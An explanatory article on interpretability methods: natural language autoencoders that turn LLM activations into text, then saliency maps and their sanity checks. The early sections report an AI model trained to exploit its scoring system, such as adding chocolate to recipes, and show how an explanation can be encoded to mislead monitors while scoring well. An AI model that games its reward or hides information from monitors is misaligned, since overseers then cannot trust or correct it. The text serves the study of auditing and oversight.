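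Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in text without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing at the end of a passage, so that they would start out using readable English. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations, where always predicting the average would score 0%.

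Because the reconstructor accepts any text, researchers can edit an explanation and test how the edit changes the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, edited related words to match, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model had been giving even numbers when asked for an odd one, and it switched to odd numbers more often after this edit than after a random change to its state. That comparison makes this better evidence than the Breakout interventions that the model uses the information in the explanation, though the couplet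 test shows that such edits often fail.

### How a false description can score well

The training reward depends only on the rebuilt activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. For example, if the verbaliser swapped "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote and the reconstructor swapped them back before it started, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person who read the text at face value would get cats and dogs the wrong way round. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the related point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

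In practice the errors are less systematic than a swap. One passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a man whose stage name was Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly identified the topic as somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The activation may have encoded the topic but not the name, in which case the verbaliser made up a name to fill the gap. Training can even reward an invented name if the reconstructor has learned to treat it as a sign of the topic.

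The example comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which checked the claims in explanations from four publicly released autoencoders. Depending on the autoencoder, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. Yet the explanations were informative enough for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. The source text is an imperfect standard because an activation might hold information the text doesn't state, but a name that the text contradicts is still an error.

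More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with the reconstruction score.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder on explanations that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible. The score stayed high partly because Claude, even when told to make everything up, still quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word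 reached 67%, so the other paragraphs added very little to the score. Training did remove useless text. A sentence about destroying Carthage, which the researchers had added to every starting explanation, disappeared within 100 rounds.

Developers can reward accurate explanations directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a final 50 rounds of training in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, but when the researchers applied the reward throughout training, they became vague. The judge could check claims only against the text that the explained model had read, so it could not check claims about that model's own processing, which auditors care about most.

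### Testing the translations against the transcript

An auditor usually has the conversation as well as the activations, so a translation of the activations is useful only if it reveals something the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 conversations for each of two models. A language model acting as a monitor had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar accounts with one or two details changed. A score of 0% means the monitor did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% means it ranked the accounts perfectly. Monitors that read the autoencoder's explanation scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. Monitors given the transcript scored 92–100%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, so they conveyed the subject but not the details.

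The transcript was bound to do best in that comparison because it contained enough information to answer every question. Denamganaï therefore added a question that the transcript couldn't answer, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and determined the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors recovered little of this information from them. Activation oracles and the logit lens also fell short of the probe.

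*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour that arose without planted hints. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that generated random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, regardless of which agent made them.

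The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that changed behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of cases. Like someone using a probe, the agents could see that a piece of information was present but had to guess whether it affected the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Results on their hint test with Qwen3-8B stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training. Denamganaï's probe detected the hint's influence in activations whose translations left it out, which suggests a different explanation for at least some cases. The models and tasks differed, so both explanations could be right.

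The translations do better when a model has information that it can't or won't state. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, the historical period of a book, or the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate from translations of its own activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the benefit depends on which model reads the translations.

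Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system scoring its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded this. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scorer. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder sometimes mentioned this explicitly, and agents given those explanations could find the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues caution that researchers had implanted the behaviour through narrow training, which may make it unusually easy to detect.

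An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, a flaw that nobody had planted. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, searched for them, and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

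## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map shows attributions, the scores for each part of the input, as colours over the image. Developers often use these maps to look for shortcuts. *Saliency Maps* (Sankaran, 2026) describes a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The map highlighted a hospital's tag in the corner of the film, much like the printed marker in the example of the two X-ray classifiers.

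There are many ways to calculate the scores, and they can give different results for the same model and input. Two functions simple enough to work through by hand show why. The product function is f = x₁ × x₂, with input (2, 3) and output 6. The plateau function is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Its input is x = 2.

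### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of a class score S:

attribution of xᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A saliency map shows how sensitive a chosen score is to a slight change in each pixel. One backward pass from that score gives the values for all the pixels. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has the gradient (3, 2) at the point (2, 3), so raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03.

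At x = 2, the plateau function has a gradient of 0 because small changes in x don't affect the output. Yet moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to show how gradients can miss an important input. Researchers call this problem saturation. It also affects softmax probabilities, which barely respond to small changes when a classifier is very confident.

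Another method multiplies the gradient by the input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this is exactly what each input adds to the score. In other models, it estimates how much the score would fall if the input were set to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. For the product function, the result is (6, 6), which adds up to twice the function's output. For the plateau function, the result is still 0.

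SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

attribution of xᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂S/∂xᵢ, measured at x + noise

SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of an image and averages their gradient maps, which estimates how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel across very similar images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* after finding that a pixel's gradient could fluctuate sharply between images that people couldn't tell apart. They recommended noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The resulting maps looked cleaner, but they judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that the speckle in an ordinary gradient map might reflect how the network really works.

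### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients measure how each input contributed to the change in output between a reference input, called the baseline, and the actual input. With x′ as the baseline, the formula is

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, the software creates a series of images between the baseline and the input, averages their gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

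For the product function with baseline (0, 0), the point a fraction α of the way along the path is (2α, 3α), where the gradient is (3α, 2α). The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average gradient is (1.5, 1). Multiplying by (2, 3) gives (3, 3). For the plateau function, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is one half. Multiplying by 2 gives 1.

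In both cases the attributions add up to the change in output. This property is called completeness:

Σ attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of each input's gradient times its movement, and these changes add up to the total change in output. Completeness also gives attributions a unit, so an attribution of 3 means 3 points of the model's output.

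Software can only take a finite number of steps. With a single step that measures the gradient at the input, the attributions for the product function are (6, 6), the same as gradient times input. With 50 steps, they are about (3.06, 3.06). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to add up the attributions and use more steps if the total is wrong. This check can't detect whether credit is divided wrongly between the inputs, because attributions of (0, 6) would also add up to the correct total of 6.

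### Choosing a baseline

(0, 6) is the correct answer for a different baseline. If the path starts at (2, 0), only x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same, and so is the total, because the output is 0 at both (2, 0) and (0, 0). But the input is now compared with one in which only x₂ is missing.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image. But black pixels match that baseline and always get an attribution of 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A white baseline would allow the ball to get credit, but not the background. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider zero baselines almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A blurred image keeps the broad areas of colour, though, so those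 areas get little credit even if the model relies on them.

Developers can also average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. The averaged attributions then add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. For text, a common baseline replaces the list of numbers representing each word with zeros, which corresponds to no real word.

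These choices can greatly affect the result. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions. The two benchmarks for explaining a refused loan raise the same difficulty. The baseline should follow from the comparison the user cares about, and a published map is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

### Grad-CAM

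A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer because that layer responds to complex features, such as parts of objects, but still records roughly where they are.

1. Compute the gradient of the class score, before softmax, with respect to every activation in the layer.
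2. Average the gradients over each feature map Aᵏ to get one weight, αₖ, per map.
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the saliency map highlights that region. Where they are 0 and 5, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. ReLU is applied because the saliency map is meant to show which regions contain features that raise the class's score, so evidence against the class does not appear in it.

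Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because, without it, maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. Grad-CAM requires only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its values do not add up to the score. Averaging can also hide where a feature matters. If a feature raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its weight is zero and the map shows it on neither side. A later variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging for this reason.

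### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a is a unit's activation and w is the weight of a connection, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit with a relevance of 3 that received 4 from one unit and 2 from another passes back 2 and 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 4 and −3.9 add up to only 0.1, so the units would receive 40 and −39 times the relevance. A common variant therefore adds a small number, ε, to the sum before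 dividing by it. According to Sarpong and Commey, this variant gives the same result as gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases (added constants).

LRP describes how contributions inside a particular network made up the score, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

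The functions f and g have the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. For this input, the basic rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect of LRP, since chance differences in training could change the explanation without changing any prediction. The objection is good if the explanation is meant to describe the model's behaviour, but weaker if it is meant to describe the mechanism, because f and g do take different steps. Someone would still have to show that LRP's numbers describe those steps correctly.

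### Hiding parts of the input

Occlusion covers part of the image, often with a grey square, and measures how far the score falls:

attribution of a patch = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Occlusion slides a square across the image and measures how much the model's output drops when each area is covered. For the product function, setting either input to 0 removes the whole output of 6, so the attributions are (6, 6). For the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so the attributions are (0, 0). Occlusion therefore double-counts credit when the output requires both inputs, and assigns none when either input is enough.

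RISE hides many parts at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, generate a small grid of random zeros and ones, enlarge it to a smooth mask, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it. After doing this many times, they calculate each pixel's importance from the N masks M₁, M₂ and so on:

importance of a pixel = Σ f(x × Mₙ) × Mₙ(pixel) / (N × average mask value)

RISE calculates a pixel's importance as the average score the model gives to the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. In a photograph of several sheep, a network also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues use coarse masks because hiding pixels independently could change the score erratically and would require far more samples.

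If RISE keeps each input of the product function half the time, both inputs get a score of 3, because the output is 6 when the other input is also visible and 0 otherwise. These scores match those from integrated gradients only by coincidence, since keeping each input 30% of the time would lower both to 1.8.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one near a single input, such as an image.

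1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create many copies with random superpixels hidden, and record the score of each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, using only a few of them.
5. Use the coefficients as attributions.

The product function has four possible copies, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 6. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit is −1.5 + 3z₁ + 3z₂, where z is 1 for a visible input and 0 for a hidden one. The attributions are (3, 3), but the linear model predicts 4.5 for the intact input instead of 6. LIME finds the simple weighted sum that best imitates the model near the input, but even the best one can be a poor imitation.

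The map also depends on how LIME divides the image into superpixels. If one superpixel contains both a dog's ear and part of a fence, LIME can't score them separately. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) examines the choice of division method, which users can easily overlook because LIME has a default.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, they add the inputs one at a time, record how much each changes the output, and average over every possible order:

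attribution of xᵢ = average over all orders of [f(earlier inputs and xᵢ) − f(earlier inputs)]

In the product function with a zero baseline, adding x₁ first changes nothing, and adding x₂ then raises the output by 6. If x₂ is added first, the increase of 6 comes from adding x₁ instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each input an attribution of 3.

Shapley values are the only attributions that always meet four conditions. They add up to the total change in output from the baseline, they give equal credit to interchangeable inputs, they give none to an input that never changes the output, and they add together when two models are added together. Integrated gradients can still give different attributions from Shapley values when both use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller input. At (1, 3) with a zero baseline,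 integrated gradients give (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), because whichever input is added last raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ possible combinations of visible patches, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley values by testing them all. The SHAP methods make the calculation practical. KernelSHAP tests a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that testing all of them would give the exact Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

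Users must also choose how to fill in inputs that are treated as missing. Suppose a credit model uses only income, but the data also includes an exact copy of the income column. If the software fills in missing values independently of the visible ones, the copy is assigned no importance. If it fills them in to be consistent with the visible values, income can be inferred from either column, so each is assigned half the importance. Independent filling shows which inputs the model uses, though it can create impossible applicants whose two incomes differ. Consistent filling shows which information predicts the output. Sarpong and Commey recommend independent filling as the default for tree models and ask researchers to always state which method they used.

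### Why the answers differ

| Method | Product at (2, 3) | Plateau at 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | 0 | What would a tiny change do? |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | 0 | What would removal do if the slope stayed the same? |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | 1 | How did each input contribute along a straight path from the baseline? |
| Occlusion | (6, 6) | 1 | What does removing this input alone do? |
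| RISE, keeping half | (3, 3) | 1 | What is the average output when this input is visible? |
| LIME, equal weights | (3, 3) | 1 | Which weighted sum best imitates the model? |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | 1 | What does each input add, averaged over all orders? |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient shows whether a slightly brighter scan would change a diagnosis, so 0 is the right answer on the plateau. Finding what raised the score above that of a blank scan requires a method that compares the two scans.

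Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share the same baseline and other settings. Even then, as the min function shows, two methods may divide credit by different rules. This makes the disagreement less alarming, but it also means that users who haven't chosen a question in advance can run several methods and keep the map they like best.

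### From scores to a picture

Several other choices can change the saliency map even when the model stays the same, including which output to explain. A map for the raw "cat" score shows which pixels raise or lower that score. A map for the cat's softmax probability also credits pixels that only lower the "dog" score, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

The treatment of negative gradients also matters, because taking absolute values hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps of photographs. They point out that a dark ball on a bright background may have negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background may have positive ones. For white handwritten digits on black, the sign was informative because a positive gradient meant evidence for the digit.

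A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest. If one pixel has a value of 100 and the others are below 1, an ordinary colour scale turns almost the whole map black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. Many programs also stretch each map to fill the colour scale, so a map whose largest value is 0.001 can look as vivid as one whose largest value is 10.

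Multiplying a saliency map by the image makes the map look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none.

Grad-CAM produces coarse maps. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer produced a 14 by 14 grid of values. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the software blends neighbouring blocks into a smooth heatmap. The outline of a highlighted area comes from this blending, so it can't show whether the model used a small lesion or the tissue beside it. Each value also depends on pixels well outside its block, because earlier layers mix in information from the surroundings.

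Sarpong and Commey include these display choices in a checklist of what researchers should report, along with the baseline and the output they explained.

### "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

Most saliency maps explain a single class, but people often want a comparison between classes. In a November 2025 taxonomy, Elisha and colleagues classify maps by whether a map explains a class by itself or against an alternative, and by whether it concerns a narrow class such as "husky" or a broad group such as "dog".

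Suppose a dog's snout adds 3 points to the husky score and 3 to the shih-tzu score, while its fur adds 1 point to the husky score and takes 1 from the shih-tzu score.

| Region | Why husky? | Why husky and not shih-tzu? |
|---|---|---|
| Snout | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

The snout matters most for "Why husky?" but is irrelevant to the choice between the breeds. A map for pneumonia alone could similarly mislead a radiologist who wants to know why a model predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure, since it may mostly highlight signs that the two conditions share.

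To make a contrastive map, developers can explain the difference between two class scores instead of a single score. With integrated gradients, this gives the same result as subtracting one map from the other if both use the same baseline. With Grad-CAM, they have to subtract before applying ReLU, because ReLU removes the negative evidence. Stretching each map to the same colour scale before subtracting would also distort the comparison.

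Elisha and colleagues show three maps of one photograph of a sports car. The maps explain why the network chose "sports car", why it did not choose "convertible", and why it did not choose any other kind of car. Elisha and colleagues had to use or build modified versions of Grad-CAM and SHAP to answer such questions, so the standard software will normally produce a map for one class.

### Methods in current use

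Most of these methods are years old and still in use. Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as the preferred methods for tabular data, and include integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and RISE among those for convolutional image networks. Sankaran's April 2026 course teaches integrated gradients with 50 steps, using the free software library Captum.

Some of these methods must be changed to work on transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models and many image models. Methods that hide parts of the input work as before, because they use only the model's outputs. For text, integrated gradients follow a path between lists of numbers that represent words, and developers then add up the values for each word. A version of Grad-CAM can work on vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps, by using the activations at each image patch, because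 the patches form a grid. Researchers have also extended LRP with rules for passing relevance through attention layers. Elisha and colleagues compared this extension with four other methods. These included attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, and a method that integrates gradients over hidden layers as well as the input.

Vision-language models answer in words, so developers must first choose a number for the saliency map to explain. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the probability of the answer's first token, such as "yes", and keep the question fixed. They consider gradients unreliable for these models because the answer depends on how the image and text interact, so they divide the image into regions and search for a small set that is enough to produce the answer when the rest are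 hidden.

A simple search adds one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most. With 64 regions, ranking them all takes 2,080 runs of the model. The search can also miss regions that matter only in combination. In the product function, keeping only x₁ or only x₂ gives 0, so neither raises the score at the first step.

Gu and colleagues test random sets of a fixed number of regions, keep the best sets, and make their regions more likely to appear in the next round. The search returns the best set it found, with no separate score for each region. Other sets may support the same answer equally well.

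## Do saliency maps depend on the trained model?

A saliency map can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison and proposes a minimum requirement for saliency methods. Replacing the network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers should change the map, and so should training the network on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either case can't be explaining anything the network learned.

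### Random weights

To test a saliency method, the researchers computed a map for a trained network, randomised the weights in the layer nearest the output, and computed the map again for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

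They compared each new map with the original in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation with signs | The order of pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of pixels by strength, whatever their sign |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | The averages, variation and patterns in small patches |
| Correlation of gradient histograms | The directions of edges in each area |

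All four were close to 0 when the researchers compared a real map with random noise.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the map look cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights.

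The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. A bird's outline stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

### Shuffled labels

For the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 8. They trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared this network's saliency maps on the test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

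When the network had only memorised random labels, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign but the digit remained easy to see, so an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

This is partly because the last two methods multiply gradients by the input, so the digit remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by replacing the gradients with random numbers.

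The layout of a convolutional network can also produce outlines in a saliency map. The researchers analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. The gradient is constant across a flat area, where the same units are active around every pixel, but changes at an edge, where different units become active. Even a random filter can produce a map that outlines the objects in a picture.

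### Missing signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped devise integrated gradients, defended it in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, and with a black baseline they all get an attribution of 0, whatever the network's weights. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation when their absolute values are compared. It is about 0.98 if 80% of the positions are 0 in both maps and the rest are unrelated positive numbers.

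When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after they randomised the output layer. Multiplying two sets of random numbers by the same image gives about the same correlation. When they restored the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to 0. The sum of the attributions also shrank as the network became more random, but rescaling each picture to fill the colour scale hides this. These results are a convincing defence of the numbers, but a less convincing one of the pictures people usually look at.

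*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input in saliency methods. On Inception, leaving this step out of integrated gradients roughly halved the structural similarity between maps from the original and randomised networks. For the language model BERT, tested on film reviews, the median similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplication.

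The difference is probably because developers add up the attributions for all the numbers that represent a word. Those numbers have no visible pattern, and positive and negative values cancel out, so little of the input is visible in the total. A method's result on photographs doesn't show how well it will work on text.

### Tasks that are too easy

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of task can distort the result. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a correct map of the trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps may be similar because both are correct.

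Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the same five classes, which included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a network with random weights but only the espresso for the trained one. It also gave different maps for trained and random networks on modified digits, including a task where the network had to detect whether half the digit was missing.

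These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the evidence is mainly example maps compared by eye, and the tasks were built to make the difference large. The experiments don't show that the method would reveal a subtler change, such as a network that relies on a dog's ears instead of its snout. Yona and Greenfeld don't claim it would, and they conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

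### Noise can earn a good score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identify a problem with the similarity measures in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The formula for structural similarity between patches A and B includes the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0. A program that ignored the network and drew random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks can resemble noise, so gradient methods may owe part of their good scores to this.

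Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake in the background, the lake can't affect the output whatever weights the upper layers have, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. The network's class scores still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed partly the same.

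They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only to establish whether there is any effect, because ranking methods by the size of the change would favour noisy maps. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on the test but better when they blurred the highlighted parts of the image.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps for about 50 slightly noisy copies of an image, then compares the averages from the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers in order, starting from the input end. Gradient methods scored worse with the averaging than without it,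 while guided backpropagation was barely affected. One drawback is that averaging removes noise that users would see in the actual maps.

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and calculates their entropy, which is 0 if all the values fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly. The score is

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

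If a map's entropy rises from 2 to 3 after the network is randomised, the score is 0.5. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive score because a random network should give a less orderly map. This test needs only two maps per image, but it ignores where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from a dog to a fence without changing its values, the score would be 0.

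The rankings changed considerably under Efficient MPRT, and guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. The revised tests were generally more reliable than the original, but none scored above 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

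### What a pass or a failure means

The maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tried changed to some extent when they randomised the network. Guided backpropagation's maps changed more when they started randomising from the input end, so its near-total failure in 2018 depended partly on the procedure. A failure is still strong evidence against using a method in the setting where it occurred. If a doctor would get the same map from the bone-age network and from a random one, the map can't help the doctor find out what the network learned, even if a better method would also have highlighted the bones.

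Passing the tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a program used a network's weights only to set the starting point of a random-number generator, then coloured the pixels at random. Its maps would pass both tests because they would change completely with the weights, but they would explain nothing. Developers can also modify a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times input and LRP by comparing attributions across all classes and setting some of them to zero. The modification may well improve the maps, but passing the tests can't establish that.

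### Recent uses

Researchers still run the weight test on new models. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a hand-sign classifier whose Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the signer's hand. After the researchers randomised the last of its four stages and the final classification layers, the maps became almost uniform. This is good evidence that the maps highlighted the hand because of the learned weights rather than edges in the photograph. Ahmed and Syfullah judged the change by eye, and used separate tests to check whether the classifier relied on the hand.

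*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests a method that divides a classifier's score among parts of an image. Randomising the learned patterns that represent each class reduced the rank correlation with the original explanations from 1 to 0, and accuracy on birds fell from 92% to 1.5%.

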